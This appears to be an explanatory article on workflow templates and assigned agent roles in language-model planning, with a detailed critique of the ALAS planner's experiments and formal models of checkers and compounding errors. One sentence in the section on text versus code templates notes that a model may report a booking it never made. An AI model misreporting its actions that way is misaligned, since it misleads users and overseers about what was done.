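# Workflow templates and assigned agent roles in language-model planning, and their effect on reliability

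## What workflow templates and assigned roles are

A language model is a program that generates text in response to text. People now use language models to make plans, such as travel itineraries, production schedules and the order of work in a software project. The simplest way is to describe the task and ask for a plan. Another way is to put the model in a scaffold, which is the prompts, code, tools and stored records through which the model works. The trained model inside the scaffold, called the base model, stays unchanged.

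Scaffolds for planning often combine a workflow template with assigned roles. A workflow template is a reusable description of a task's steps and what each step depends on. Assigned roles divide the work among agents, so that one might draw up a schedule and another check it. Developers add both hoping to make plans more reliable, but it is an open question whether they do. It is also unclear how much of any gain comes from the templates and roles themselves rather than from clearer instructions, extra computation or ordinary software.

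### Planning, and how a single request goes wrong

Planning has an exact meaning in computer science. A task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal, and a plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one where the goal holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris and a package bound for London. The actions are loading, unloading and driving between connected cities, and their order matters because the truck can't unload the package before it has been loaded.

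Everyday planning adds constraints such as deadlines and budgets, and a plan is feasible if it breaks none of the hard ones. *ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025), a paper on a multi-agent planner, gives a small household example. Sarah is hosting a family dinner at six. The turkey needs four hours, and somebody must be in the house while the oven is on. James lands at Boston airport at 1:00 and rents a car. Emily lands at 2:30 and needs a lift, as does Grandmother. Michael arrives by car at 3:00. The airport is an hour's drive from both the house and Grandmother's, which are half an hour apart. In one feasible plan, Sarah puts the turkey in by two and stays home. James waits for Emily, drives with her to pick up Grandmother, and brings them both to the house, arriving at four if collecting luggage takes no time.

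Despite failures at such tasks, some language models can plan when given a complete formal description of the problem. Corrêa and colleagues gave several models 360 freshly generated formal tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, compared with 234 for the strongest conventional planning program in the comparison. GPT-3.5, a much older model, had solved none. A traveller's request doesn't come with a complete formal description, so the model has to look up prices and timetables and keep track of them.

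Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPlanning*, tested that harder situation with 120 travel requests, each in a Chinese and an English version. The models had nine search tools and had to produce a minute-by-minute itinerary with itemised costs. Code checked each itinerary on 21 points of feasibility and on the traveller's wishes. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, the best model tested, scored 85.8 out of 100 on the average of those two measures and got the whole itinerary right in 35.0% of cases. Stronger models have appeared since, but the gap between the two scores has an arithmetic cause, since a model that meets each of twenty independent requirements 95% of the time meets all twenty only about 36% of the time.

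Some of the errors are surprisingly simple. *TravelEval* (2026), another set of test tasks for travel planning, includes a plan for a traveller with 3,000 yuan to spend. The plan gave a total of 2,930 yuan, but its items added up to 5,420, including 4,000 for flights. In a second case, GPT-4o was prompted to reason step by step. It left out days four to six of a seven-day trip and still gave a cost exactly equal to the budget. A direct request produced a complete plan within budget, so extra instruction does not always improve the plan.

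*HiMAP-Travel* (2026) calls a related failure "constraint drift." As search results and intermediate reasoning pile up, the model gives less weight to the budget stated at the start of the conversation and favors choices that look good locally over the limit on the whole trip. The loss of attention to the budget is a hypothesis, and the same paper proposes a multi-agent system as the remedy. Chang and Gerng point to a different problem, the lack of a persistent record. Between calls, a base model keeps only what the scaffold feeds back to it. If nothing records that the turkey went into the oven at two, a later call that rearranges the afternoon can schedule it again for three.

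### Templates, agents and roles

A workflow template specifies what every plan of a given type must contain. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines a workflow as a directed acyclic graph, G(V, E). V is the set of nodes, each a single operation such as a question to the user or a call to a booking service. E is the set of arrows between nodes, where an arrow from A to B means that A must finish before B starts. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows returns to its starting node, so there is always at least one order of operations that satisfies every arrow.

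Templates in use are often looser than this. A checking step may send a plan back for repair, which creates a cycle, and the sample procedure in *FlowAgent* itself has a loop that repeats until the user names a valid hospital and department. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes workflows simply as directed graphs, which is a safer definition because it allows cycles.

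For the dinner, the nodes would include roasting the turkey, watching the oven, collecting each person who has no car, and serving. Arrows run from the roasting and from every collection to "serve". The template has slots for a driver and a passenger rather than the names Emily and James, so the same graph can be reused next year when other relatives need lifts. Chang and Gerng build their templates with unfilled roles like these, which the system later binds to real people. The corresponding step for the software is role-based agent instantiation, in which the scaffold creates one prompted model call or program for each role in the template and gives it the details of the case.

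Yu and colleagues use the word "agent" only for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Others in the field use it more broadly, for any prompted model call or program that fills a role, even one that answers once and stops. The broader sense is more useful for comparing scaffolds, since many of their "agents" have very little freedom.

The word "role" suggests a character, and some prompts do little more than tell the model that it is a seasoned project manager. *A Review of Prominent Paradigms for LLM-Based Agents* (Li, 2024) distinguishes such personas from functional roles, in which a planner generates a sequence of actions, an actor picks a single action, and an evaluator gives feedback. In a working system, a functional role consists of a description, a set of tools and access to part of the information, and a designer can change any of these without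 changing the others.

A checker for the dinner plan has a description, tools and a share of the information. Its description is an instruction to find anyone who will not be home by six and any hour when the oven is on in an empty house. Its tools are a calculator and a table of driving times. It receives the finished schedule and the list of constraints, but not the reasoning behind the schedule, which might carry a mistake over. A single model that did all the work and had the calculator might get much of the checker's benefit without a second agent. An experiment that adds the whole role cannot show whether this is so, because it adds the description, tools and separate information together, and usually an extra pass over the plan as well.

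In practice, a role definition can be very short. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documents a feature of Claude Code, the company's coding product, in which an agent called a subagent takes over a side task from the main conversation. The sample file for a code reviewer contains a name, a line on its purpose, three tools that can read and search files but not change them, a choice of model, and a two-sentence prompt. The product's defaults determine what information the subagent receives. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, an ordinary subagent starts without the conversation history and works from a task message written by the main model, together with any standing project instructions.

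### A template as text or as code

A scaffold can impose a template in two ways. In the prompt-based way the procedure is text in the prompt, and one model reads it and conducts the whole task. In the rule-based way the procedure is a program. The program determines which step comes next and calls the model only inside a step, perhaps to phrase a question or classify a reply. Shi and colleagues write the difference as a difference in inputs. Let H be the history of actions and observations so far, G the graph, and M a model:

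- Prompt-based: next action = M(H, G written out as text)
- Rule-based, at node v: next action = M_v(the part of H visible at v, the part of G that continues from v)

With a text template, the model sees everything and can depart from the procedure at any point, while with a code template, the model at each node sees only what the program passes to it. Switching from text to code therefore changes both what information the model has at each step and whether the order of steps is enforced, so a comparison of the two tests both changes at once.

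Designers trade flexibility against compliance when they choose between code and text templates. Shi and colleagues give the example of a hospital booking assistant. Under a code template, a patient cannot pause the booking to ask about a medical condition unless a programmer has added transitions for that interruption, and the number of transitions grows quickly. A text template lets the patient ask anything, but the model may also report a booking that it never made.

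*FlowAgent* compromises by mixing natural language with code in its procedures. Operations have preconditions, so the agent must, for example, check the department before it searches for a free appointment. Before the model picks an action, a controller lists the operations that are not yet available. After the model picks one, a controller can reject it. A sample role for database queries in Anthropic's documentation also combines text and code, on a smaller scale. The prompt tells the agent to refuse requests to change data, and a short script blocks any such command the agent issues anyway.

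### From role-play to skill files

Researchers developed these designs for language models in 2023. That year, *CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, described a system with roles and almost no template. A person supplied an idea, such as a bot for trading stocks, and two roles, such as stock trader and Python programmer. One agent turned the idea into a specific task. An "AI user" in the trader's role then gave instructions one at a time, and an "AI assistant" in the programmer's role carried them out until the AI user declared the task complete. Each agent got its role from a system message, the text a model receives before a conversation begins.

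In early trials the agents swapped roles, repeated instructions back to each other and fell into endless loops of messages. The remedy was to add more instructions, including "Never flip roles!" Human judges and GPT-4 both rated the results above single answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the role-playing pair had a whole conversation to produce theirs.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) added the template, basing it on standard operating procedures, the written routines organisations use to standardise their work. It simulated a software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance engineer. Agents exchanged documents in fixed formats instead of chatting. Every document went into a shared pool, each role subscribed to the kinds it needed, and an agent started work only once it had received everything it depended on. Roles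 also included specific abilities. The product manager could search the web, for instance, and the engineer could run code.

Hong and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes components to see what changes. The engineer alone scored 1.0 on a four-point scale for whether the software ran, and a team of four scored 4.0. Human corrections fell from 10 to 2.5, and the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. The test covered only two tasks, and every added role brought its own document and model calls as well as a job title. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) examined the original 2023 code and traced a weakness to the fixed order of roles. Each role works from the previous role's output and not from the shared workspace, so files end up where the architect's early design put them, which may not be where the task needs them.

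By 2026 templates and roles had become ordinary product features. One example is the skill, a template written as text. In the open format that Agent Skills describes, a skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. The agent first loads only the skill's name and description, then reads and follows the full instructions when a task matches. Anthropic developed the format, and Microsoft's *Agent Skills* documentation recommends it for turning multi-step tasks into "repeatable, auditable workflows".

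Claude Code can also express the template as code. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes its options by "who holds the plan". With skills and subagents, the main model decides turn by turn what to do next. In a dynamic workflow, a script holds the loops, branches and intermediate results. The script may not read the clock or draw random numbers, so a relaunched run repeats the same calls, although the agents' answers can still differ in a fresh run. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) dates the release of dynamic workflows to late May 2026. It describes the model writing the scaffold itself for the task at hand, which is new since *MetaGPT*. A user can then save the script and run it again.

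### Four meanings of "more reliable"

Reliability is usually measured by average success, the share of tasks on which a system produces a fully acceptable plan. A system can violate fewer constraints without producing more fully acceptable plans. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Max (in its reasoning mode) had almost the same combined travel score, 62.4 and 62.8, but 5.9% of Gemini's itineraries were fully correct, compared with 13.8% of Qwen's. A system whose errors are concentrated in a few plans gets more plans entirely right than one that spreads the same number of errors over all of them.

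A system can also vary less between runs without succeeding more often on average. Two systems could each succeed half the time, with one always solving the same half of the tasks and the other solving any given task on every second attempt. A user could learn which tasks to hand over only with the consistent system. Zhang and colleagues ran every task four times and averaged the results, which makes the estimate more stable but hides this difference. Measuring how often several runs in a row all succeed would show it.

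A system that writes excellent first plans might still be poor at recovering from disruption. Suppose Emily's plane lands at 4:45. The route by way of Grandmother's would now bring the party home at 6:15. In a good repair, James and Emily go straight to the house, arriving at 5:45, and Michael makes the one-hour round trip to fetch Grandmother. The plan for Sarah and the turkey doesn't change. Chang and Gerng designed ALAS around local repairs of this kind because, they argue, replanning everything can undo work already under way.

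Plans can also differ in efficiency, as can the methods that produce them. The original and repaired dinner plans are both feasible, but the original takes 90 minutes of driving and the repaired one takes 120. Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners typically solve their tasks within seconds on one processor core, while language models need clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. Scaffolds add more computation. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code session uses more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and takes longer if it plans a workflow for every substantial task.

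*MetaGPT* used 31,255 tokens per software project, against 19,292 for ChatDev, a rival whose agents communicated through dialogue. But it used half as many tokens per line of code, because it wrote more than three times as much code. Whether that makes it more efficient depends on whether the extra code was needed.

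## A complete scaffold tested against a bare prompt

ALAS, the planner that supplied the family dinner example, combines a workflow template with assigned roles. In May 2025 Chang and Gerng tested it against language models given the same tasks in plain requests. ALAS found shorter routes for a ride-sharing service, recovered better from a delayed flight and came close to the best known schedules on one of two main sets of factory problems. These results are weaker evidence for templates and roles than for the whole system, because ALAS also added constraints, ran repeated checks and used conventional scheduling software.

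### From a task description to running agents

ALAS starts with a language model that Chang and Gerng call the meta-planner. It reads the task and extracts the roles, which for the dinner are a cook, two drivers and someone to watch the oven. Each role becomes a node in the template. The meta-planner then identifies how the nodes depend on each other. These dependencies can concern time (the turkey must be ready by six), place (a driver has to be where the passenger is) or safety (the oven needs a supervisor).

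Next, the meta-planner specifies an agent for every node and every dependency. Each specification has five parts:

α = ⟨β, c, w, e, L⟩

Here β covers the agent's links to other agents and the format of their messages, c its capabilities, w its working context, e its efficiency limits, and L what it must log. Each agent also has a "compensation agent", whose specification adds a recovery procedure and a history of what has gone wrong. A driver's agent might update the arrival time and process the fare, while its compensation agent finds another route or driver.

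A separate validator then checks the template for faults in the graph, broken constraints and failures that no recovery partner covers. If it finds any, the meta-planner revises the template and the validator checks it again. Chang and Gerng keep the validator apart from the planner because they think models are poor judges of their own work, and they cite Gödel's incompleteness theorem as inspiration. The theorem concerns what formal systems of arithmetic can prove, and it doesn't rule out checking a dinner schedule by addition. A better, practical reason for the separation is that a separate checker won't necessarily repeat the planner's mistakes.

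To turn the specifications into software, ALAS first searches public repositories such as GitHub for programs that fit, and ranks them by a weighted score for criteria such as capabilities and message format. If nothing fits, a language model writes the agent. The result may be code, a prompt, settings for an outside service or a mixture, so some ALAS "agents" may run without any language model. Chang and Gerng list reliance on correct generated code as a limitation, and accept that complex or high-risk uses may need human oversight.

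ALAS then assigns the roles to real people and vehicles. In the dinner template, either James or Michael can be the first driver. This could help when James is late, because Michael can take over the role without changes to the rest of the template.

As the plan runs, the agents start in order of their dependencies and write each change to a stored log. One agent compares planned and actual times. It treats a small difference as normal, issues a warning for a larger one and reports a violation beyond a set threshold. ALAS then looks for the lowest-cost feasible change, and can use the log to return to an earlier state.

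### Local repair on a small factory schedule

The paper's clearest account of a repair comes from job-shop scheduling, the standard problem of ordering work in a factory. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations. Each operation needs a particular machine for a set time, and a machine handles one operation at a time. The usual aim is to minimise the makespan, the time from the start of work to the end of the last operation.

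Chang and Gerng use an example with five jobs and three machines, M0, M1 and M2. A conventional solver produced the starting schedule, which has a makespan of 19. Then M1 breaks down from time 5 to time 8.

ALAS first pushes work back. The third operation of job 2 was due on M1, and its start moves to 8. This holds up the work behind it, so the agent for M1 notifies the agent for M2. There the second operation of job 3 moves to time 19 and the third operation of job 1 to time 22. M2's agent in turn notifies M0's, and the third operation of job 3 moves to time 22. The makespan is now 26. (A figure caption in the paper gives 22 for this stage, but the text derives 26.)

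ALAS then reorders the queue on M1. The third operations of jobs 2 and 4 are the last in their jobs, so no other operation depends on them and both can move to the end. This lets the first operation of job 3 and the second operation of job 1 start seven units earlier. Bringing work forward can mean moving half-finished parts ahead of plan, so ALAS applies a penalty, here one unit for job 3. The time saved exceeds the penalty, and the makespan falls to 22, which is the original 19 plus the three units of downtime.

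The published procedure marks each operation as finished, in progress or waiting, moves the late ones, passes the delays along and tries some swaps. These steps are all arithmetic on start and end times, so they don't require a language model.

The procedure also requires little computation. If J jobs of up to O operations each share M machines, the average queue holds about JO/M operations. Comparing every pair in one queue takes on the order of (JO/M)² steps, so all M queues take on the order of J²O²/M. Chang and Gerng add JMO steps for passing delays between machines. With 50 jobs, 20 machines and 20 operations per job, the two terms are 50,000 and 20,000.

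However, a repair that takes little computation may miss the best schedule. In their November 2025 revision of the paper, the same two researchers, Geng and Chang (the first version spells the first name "Gerng"), prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a limited number of edits can bring a schedule under a target time, so no polynomial-time method for it is known. Local repair is attractive because it leaves most of the plan unchanged. *Replan, Repair, or Edit? (2026)*, a test of travel planners, likewise found that local repairs made fewer edits than full replanning.

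### Shorter routes to the airport

In the ride-sharing test, four passengers at locations A, B, C and D must reach Boston airport by 8:45, 8:50, 8:55 and 9:00 respectively. Three cars, each with room for two passengers, start at A, C and E. Any two of the city locations are 10 km apart. The airport is 35 km from A, 33 km from B, 36 km from C and 34 km from D. The planner should minimise the total distance driven.

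The best plan leaves the car at E unused. The car at A collects the passenger there, then drives 10 km to B for the second passenger and 33 km to the airport, a total of 43 km. The car at C drives 10 km to D and 34 km to the airport, a total of 44 km. Together they drive 87 km. No plan can be shorter, because reaching B and D takes at least two city legs, four passengers in two-seat cars need at least two trips to the airport, and B and D are the two pickup points closest to the airport.

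Geng and Chang (2025) published this problem and its 87 km solution in *REALM-Bench* about three months before the ALAS paper. They also showed the route that both GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 planned, which used all three cars and totaled 123 km. One car took two passengers from A and B (43 km), another took one from C (36 km), and the third drove from E to fetch the passenger at D (44 km). This route is 36 km longer than the solution because the passenger at C gets a separate trip.

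In the ALAS experiment, each method planned the rides ten times, and every plan met the deadlines. ALAS's routes averaged 95.1 km, with a standard deviation (SD) of 13.04 km. Routes from the language models alone averaged 118.9 km, with an SD of 16.6 km. ALAS's average was 20% shorter. It was about 9% longer than the best possible plan, compared with 37% for the models alone. Chang and Gerng report p < 0.01 for the difference. The means and SDs give a t-statistic of about 3.6 if each method had ten runs, which is consistent with that p-value.

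The test gives much less support to a claim of greater consistency. ALAS's smaller SD goes with a smaller mean, and as a share of the mean the spread is almost the same:

- ALAS: 13.04 / 95.1 = 13.7%
- Models alone: 16.6 / 118.9 = 14.0%

Even in kilometres, the difference could easily be due to chance. With ten runs on each side, one variance would have to be about four times the other to be significant at the 5% level in an F-test, the usual test for comparing spreads. Here the ratio is 1.6. The baseline figure also combines four models, so part of its spread may come from differences between them.

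Chang and Gerng then changed the task partway through. The passenger at B cancelled at 8:05, and a new passenger at F needed to reach the airport by 9:30. ALAS replanned successfully in all ten runs. The models alone often lost track of cars, assigned the same trip twice or ignored the new deadline, though the paper gives no count of these failures. The 87 km plan can easily accommodate the change because the unused car at E can reach F in ten minutes and the airport in another nineteen.

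It is unclear how much the division into roles contributed to the shorter routes, because Chang and Gerng write in the appendix that "our Monte Carlo solver" found good solutions to this problem. A Monte Carlo solver is an ordinary program that tries many random candidates and keeps the best. They defend the agents for other reasons, for instance that a company could add a pricing agent without changing the routing, or that agents could respond to traffic in parallel. These are reasonable arguments about software design, but one problem with four passengers can't test them.

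### The late flight and the dinner at six

Chang and Gerng also tested the family dinner, first as a static plan and then with a disruption. In the static version, ALAS produced a feasible schedule in all ten runs. Without ALAS, the models made mistakes in their first attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the turkey in the oven at ten in the morning and counted a one-hour drive as 45 minutes. DeepSeek R1 allowed one hour for a round trip to the airport that takes two.

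Those errors would not have prevented the dinner. With the true drive times, Claude's schedule still brings everyone home by 5:30 and DeepSeek's by 5:15, though Emily would have waited a long time at the airport in both. Both models produced feasible plans after one request for a revision, while GPT-4o needed two. According to the appendix, Gemini 2.5 Pro "consistently" produced feasible schedules, as ALAS did.

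In the second version, the planner is told at noon that James will land at four instead of one. ALAS again succeeded in all ten runs, while DeepSeek and Claude each failed in seven out of ten. Some of their plans put Emily in a taxi, which the task did not allow. Others collected Grandmother too late or missed dinner. ALAS took longer, 12.1 seconds compared with 4.8.

Chance is a poor explanation for this difference. If seven failures fell at random among twenty runs, ten for each method, all seven would fall on a given method only about once in 650 tries. But ten successes don't establish that ALAS is highly reliable. If its true failure rate were p, it would succeed ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. So a system that fails on this task a quarter of the time could still produce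 the reported result.

ALAS solved the problem by sending Michael, who was already driving up from New York, straight to the airport to meet Emily. The paper gives two versions of the rest of his route, both of which work. In the text, he and Emily drive directly to Grandmother's and then home, which takes 90 minutes. In the printed schedule, he takes Emily home first and then fetches Grandmother, which takes 120 minutes. James gets home at exactly six, although the task in the main text asks for everyone to be home before six.

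Rerouting Michael was clever but unnecessary. If he drives home as planned and arrives at 3:00, he can leave at once and reach the airport at 4:00, Grandmother's at 5:00 and home at 5:30. One printed failure comes close to this schedule. Michael leaves home at 3:15, spends half an hour at the airport with Emily, who landed at 2:30, and takes her straight home. The output then states that Grandmother cannot join the dinner. Its conclusion that no solution existed was wrong, but a user would at least know that the plan had failed.

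Chang and Gerng blame such failures on information lost in long prompts and on the models' lack of stored state. Neither explanation is fully convincing here, because the whole dinner problem fits on half a page and a model that continues the same conversation still has its earlier schedule in its context. Chang and Gerng also mention greedy, one-shot rescheduling, which fits the printed failure better, since checking the route again might have fixed it.

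The choice of models for the disruption test is also odd. According to the appendix, only ALAS, DeepSeek and Claude took part because they had "survived" the static test, but Gemini had done better there than DeepSeek and Claude. The seven failures in ten therefore come from two of the weaker baselines, and the test does not show how ALAS would compare with the best one. Newer models have since replaced all four baselines.

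### Near-optimal factory schedules

The largest experiment used published sets of job-shop problems, which come with the best makespans found so far. The results are percentage gaps above those values. A gap of 20% means the method's schedule takes 1,200 hours when the best known schedule takes 1,000.

On the Taillard problems, a widely used set with up to 100 jobs and 20 machines, ALAS had a mean gap of 0.86%. Three machine-learning methods had gaps of 25%, 18% and 15%. On the harder Demirkol problems, ALAS's gap was 19.09%, slightly below one learned method's 21%. A simple rule that always runs the shortest waiting operation first had a gap of 36%. When Chang and Gerng simulated 20 random machine failures on the Demirkol problems, ALAS's gap was 19.8%. They also report gaps of zero on three other sets.

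These figures are hard to credit to the agents because of how ALAS gets its first schedule. The prompt tells the language model to recommend existing solvers, compare them and return the schedule with the shortest makespan. Either the model or a local computer may run the solver. For one Demirkol problem, GPT-4o suggested a genetic algorithm and Claude suggested tabu search, which improves a schedule through small changes while avoiding those it tried recently. Engineers have refined such methods for decades, and Chang and Gerng write that classical methods consistently beat language models on static problems like these.

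Many of the methods ALAS is compared with are rules for choosing the next operation quickly, so a solver that can search through many complete schedules ought to beat them. It would be more useful to compare ALAS's final schedule with the chosen solver's schedule before ALAS changes it. Chang and Gerng compare ALAS with and without local repair and report that repair improves the schedules further, but both versions begin with the solver's help.

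Another weakness is that the figures for models working alone are guesses. According to the appendix, each model named a method and reported the makespan it "expected to achieve". Nobody can check an expected makespan for overlapping operations, and it doesn't show what the same model would achieve if it ran the solver and returned the output.

### What ALAS had besides roles

The three tests compare packages that differ in several ways at once.

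| Ingredient | ALAS | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Template and separate roles | Yes | No |
| Added common-sense constraints | Yes | Main text: no; appendix: apparently yes |
| Family preferences of the kind a person must supply | Yes | Only if it received the expanded task |
| Checks and revisions before scoring | Yes, usually up to five rounds on job-shop problems | In the static dinner test, later attempts counted as retries |
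| Stored log of events | Yes | No separate log |
| Time to replan after the late flight | 12.1 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Solver for factory schedules | Yes | Named a solver and predicted its result |

The added constraints matter most for the dinner. Before planning, Claude listed practical details that the original task left out, such as the time needed to collect luggage and rent a car. Chang and Gerng leave some other questions to a person, including who should collect Grandmother and whether she and Sarah can share a kitchen. The expanded task then allows half an hour each for luggage and car rental, and includes Grandmother's preference for Michael to fetch her. This preference hints at part of ALAS's eventual solution.

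The paper is inconsistent about which methods received this expanded task. According to the main text, all methods received the original specification, and ALAS added its template. According to the appendix, the static experiment used the expanded version for both ALAS and the four models. The printed schedules suggest that the appendix is correct, because the revised plans from DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Claude all set aside exactly half an hour for luggage and half an hour for the car, and those figures appear only in the expanded task.

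The dinner test is limited evidence about roles under either reading. If the models received only the original task, ALAS had better information than they did. If they received the expanded task, they already had much of what the scaffold produces, and Gemini used it to match ALAS on the static problem without separate agents.

Checking also gave ALAS an advantage that has little to do with specialisation, because it could reject its own drafts and submit only the final plan. In the static dinner test, by contrast, the other models' first drafts were shown as errors.

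This kind of test can show whether the complete scaffold beats a bare prompt on the chosen task. It can't show how much each part of the scaffold contributes, which would take controls such as a single model with the same added constraints, checker and computation. Ten runs on one dinner problem also don't show how a system handles ten different dinner problems. Chang and Gerng wrote the ride-sharing and dinner problems themselves and used the ride-sharing problem as a running example for the design of ALAS, so neither was a fresh test.

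### The revised version of November 2025

Geng and Chang's revision reorganises ALAS into five layers and moves more of the template into code. ALAS can now export a workflow to standard systems for running multi-step processes, including one from Amazon. Each step has explicit rules for retries, time limits and undoing its effects. Labels on the graph's arrows specify what the repair procedure may change. It can move a task's start time, swap the order of two tasks or reassign a resource, but it must not change a hard dependency.

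The revision also gives success rates for each base model with and without ALAS on 45 job-shop problems. It counts any result other than "not available" as a success. The percentages for the five problem sets imply the following totals:

| Base model | Successes alone | Successes inside ALAS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 of 45 | 30 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
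| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 of 45 | 5 of 45 |

ALAS improved Claude's results substantially but barely changed those of the other three models, even though the ALAS column uses the best variant for each model. Claude's improvement is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from the solver, the checker or the repair code as well as from the roles.

ALAS's headline success rate of 83.7% comes from choosing the best base model separately for each problem set. Choosing the same way among models working alone gives 81.6%. Both figures are simple averages over the five sets, so a set of three problems counts as much as a set of sixteen. If every problem counts equally, as it does in the rows for individual models, the rates become 35 of 45 (77.8%) for ALAS and 32 of 45 (71.1%) for the models alone. The paper reports a significant gain over GPT-4o on the Taillard set, but its table shows ALAS at 71.4% and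 GPT-4o at 85.7% on that set.

The revision includes other multi-agent systems, each with the roles of job scheduler, machine coordinator and supervisor. With GPT-4o as the base model, the best of them succeeded on 15 problems, fewer than half as many as GPT-4o alone. With Claude, the best succeeded on 17, compared with 2 for Claude alone. The effect of roles varied even within this one experiment.

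The prompts also complicate that comparison, because the single models were invited to use solvers, while the prompt printed for the multi-agent systems only requested a full schedule. Some of the sample answers don't attempt one. AutoGen wrote out two steps of a job and added that the others "continue similarly", and LangGraph gave a simplified example with a round makespan of 1,000. Much of the gap may therefore come from the multi-agent systems failing to write out hundreds of operations, which a program can do easily.

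An ablation in the revision comes closer to identifying which components help. With GPT-4o, the full system scored 98.1% on a measure called the optimal rate, compared with 45.4% without repair and 25.4% without validation. With Claude, the scores were 85.5%, 63.8% and 55.9%, and the other two models showed smaller drops. This suggests that validation and repair account for much of the system's score. The scores need cautious interpretation, though, because the optimal rate can't be the share of problems solved optimally, since AutoGen with Claude scored 92.1% on it without a single success.

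In this version, ordinary code does the checking and repair. The checker tests whether each operation starts after the previous one in its job has ended, whether two operations overlap on a machine, and whether any jobs are missing. The repair code delays conflicting operations and tries swapping neighbours. As published, the checks do not compare each operation's length with the length given in the task. If an operation's start and end times are in the wrong order, the last repair step sets its end to one unit after its start. A schedule could therefore pass the check with an operation too short to do in practice.

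In one run with a printed log, the first schedule had 88 violations, and five rounds of repair reduced them to 76, 28, 10, 6 and finally 2. But the last check also found that three jobs were missing. The problem has 20 jobs with 15 operations each, and the schedule contained only 244 of the 300 operations. The repair code could rearrange operations but couldn't restore missing ones. ALAS tried to replan from scratch, then stopped with a message that someone might need to intervene.

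The revision's claimed savings also depend on what ALAS is compared with. The abstract reports a 60% reduction in token use, but the paper's tables show 52.3% fewer tokens and 60.9% lower cost. Both savings are relative to the average of the other multi-agent systems, which AutoGen's heavy token use dominates. The six other combinations of system and model averaged about 4,100 tokens per problem, roughly half of ALAS's 8,393. The tables give no corresponding token count for a single model, so they can't show that ALAS is cheaper than a plain request.

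### REALM-Bench in other hands

REALM-Bench, the collection that contains the ride-sharing and dinner problems, began with 11 tasks, ranging from a campus tour for one group to disaster relief and the construction of a data centre. Geng and Chang grade the tasks by how many activities run in parallel, how strongly those activities depend on each other and how often something goes wrong. Their current version has 14 tasks.

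A shared collection makes it easier for other researchers to test the same claims, provided everyone is solving the same problem. The original specifications don't always ensure this. In the data-centre task, the description specifies one million specialised chips, but the table specifies 100,000. The two also give different times for installing power and cooling, so two careful teams could produce different plans that are both correct.

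Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, also had practical difficulties. RAC is a recovery layer that developers can add to an existing agent without rewriting it. REALM-Bench supplied only problem descriptions, so the team had to build the tools that agents would use to solve the problems. They compared RAC with SagaLLM, a relative of ALAS that Chang and Geng, in *SagaLLM*, designed to store state and undo completed steps after a failure. The published SagaLLM code did not run properly, and its developers did not reply when the team wrote to them, so the team modified the code themselves.

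Perera and colleagues report that, on complex problems, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better than leading recovery methods based on language models in both response time and token use. Part of that advantage may reflect their own tools and their repairs to SagaLLM. RAC is related to ALAS but is a different system, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the ride-sharing and dinner results.

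## Formal arguments about dividing a plan among roles

Mathematical models can isolate the effect of roles, unlike tests of complete systems such as ALAS, but real systems only partly meet the models' assumptions. The argument for dividing a plan is that errors accumulate over many steps and a checker can stop them. The argument against is that one model can play every role in turn without losing information between roles.

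### Compounding errors and the value of a checker

If a plan takes n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the plan, then the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and n = 20, that is about 36%, the same as for a plan with twenty independent requirements that are each met with probability 0.95.

Now add a checker that catches a share d of the failed steps. Each time it catches one, the planner gets a second attempt, which again succeeds with probability p. The chance that a step ends well rises to

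p + (1 − p)dp

With d = 0.8, this comes to 0.988 per step and about 79% for the plan. With d = 0.2, it is 0.9595 per step and 44% for the plan. The twenty checks account for most of the extra computation, since even the better checker triggers less than one retry per plan on average.

The formula assumes that the checker never rejects a good step. If it rejects a share f of them and the planner redoes those too, the gain per step becomes p(1 − p)(d − f). A checker that rejects good and bad steps equally often therefore adds work without improving reliability.

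Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use the same formula but split d into two parts. Let q be the share of errors that the checker would catch if its mistakes were independent of the planner's, and let ρ be the probability that both fail for the same reason. Then d = q(1 − ρ). A checker with q = 0.8 that fails for the same reason as the planner three times out of four has d = 0.2, which lowers the result in the example from 79% to 44%.

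A checker built on the same base model could easily have such blind spots. In the dinner test, Claude counted a one-hour drive as 45 minutes. A second call to Claude might accept the same figure, even if prompted to look for mistakes, while a table of driving times would expose the error. Retries may also succeed less often than first attempts, because the steps that fail tend to be the hard ones. If only half the retries succeed, the checker with d = 0.8 brings the plan's chance of success to 54%.

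None of this requires the checker to be a separate agent. Anchan and Sen consider it plausible but not established that a fresh call catches more errors than a model reviewing its own work in the same conversation. They suggest testing this by running the same checking prompt on the same drafts, both in a fresh call and in the conversation that produced them.

Independence between steps is a strong assumption as well. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with p = 0.99, and half are hard, with p = 0.91. The average is still 0.95, but twenty-step plans succeed 48% of the time rather than 36%, because the failures cluster in the hard tasks. An error in one step can also cause errors in later steps. In a bookkeeping test by Anchan and Sen, some steps charged a percentage fee on the current balance. Late in the task, 3 of the 55 fee steps that started from a correct balance failed, compared with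 283 of the 340 that started from a wrong one. Similarly, a wrong arrival time in a travel plan can cause errors in the steps that depend on it.

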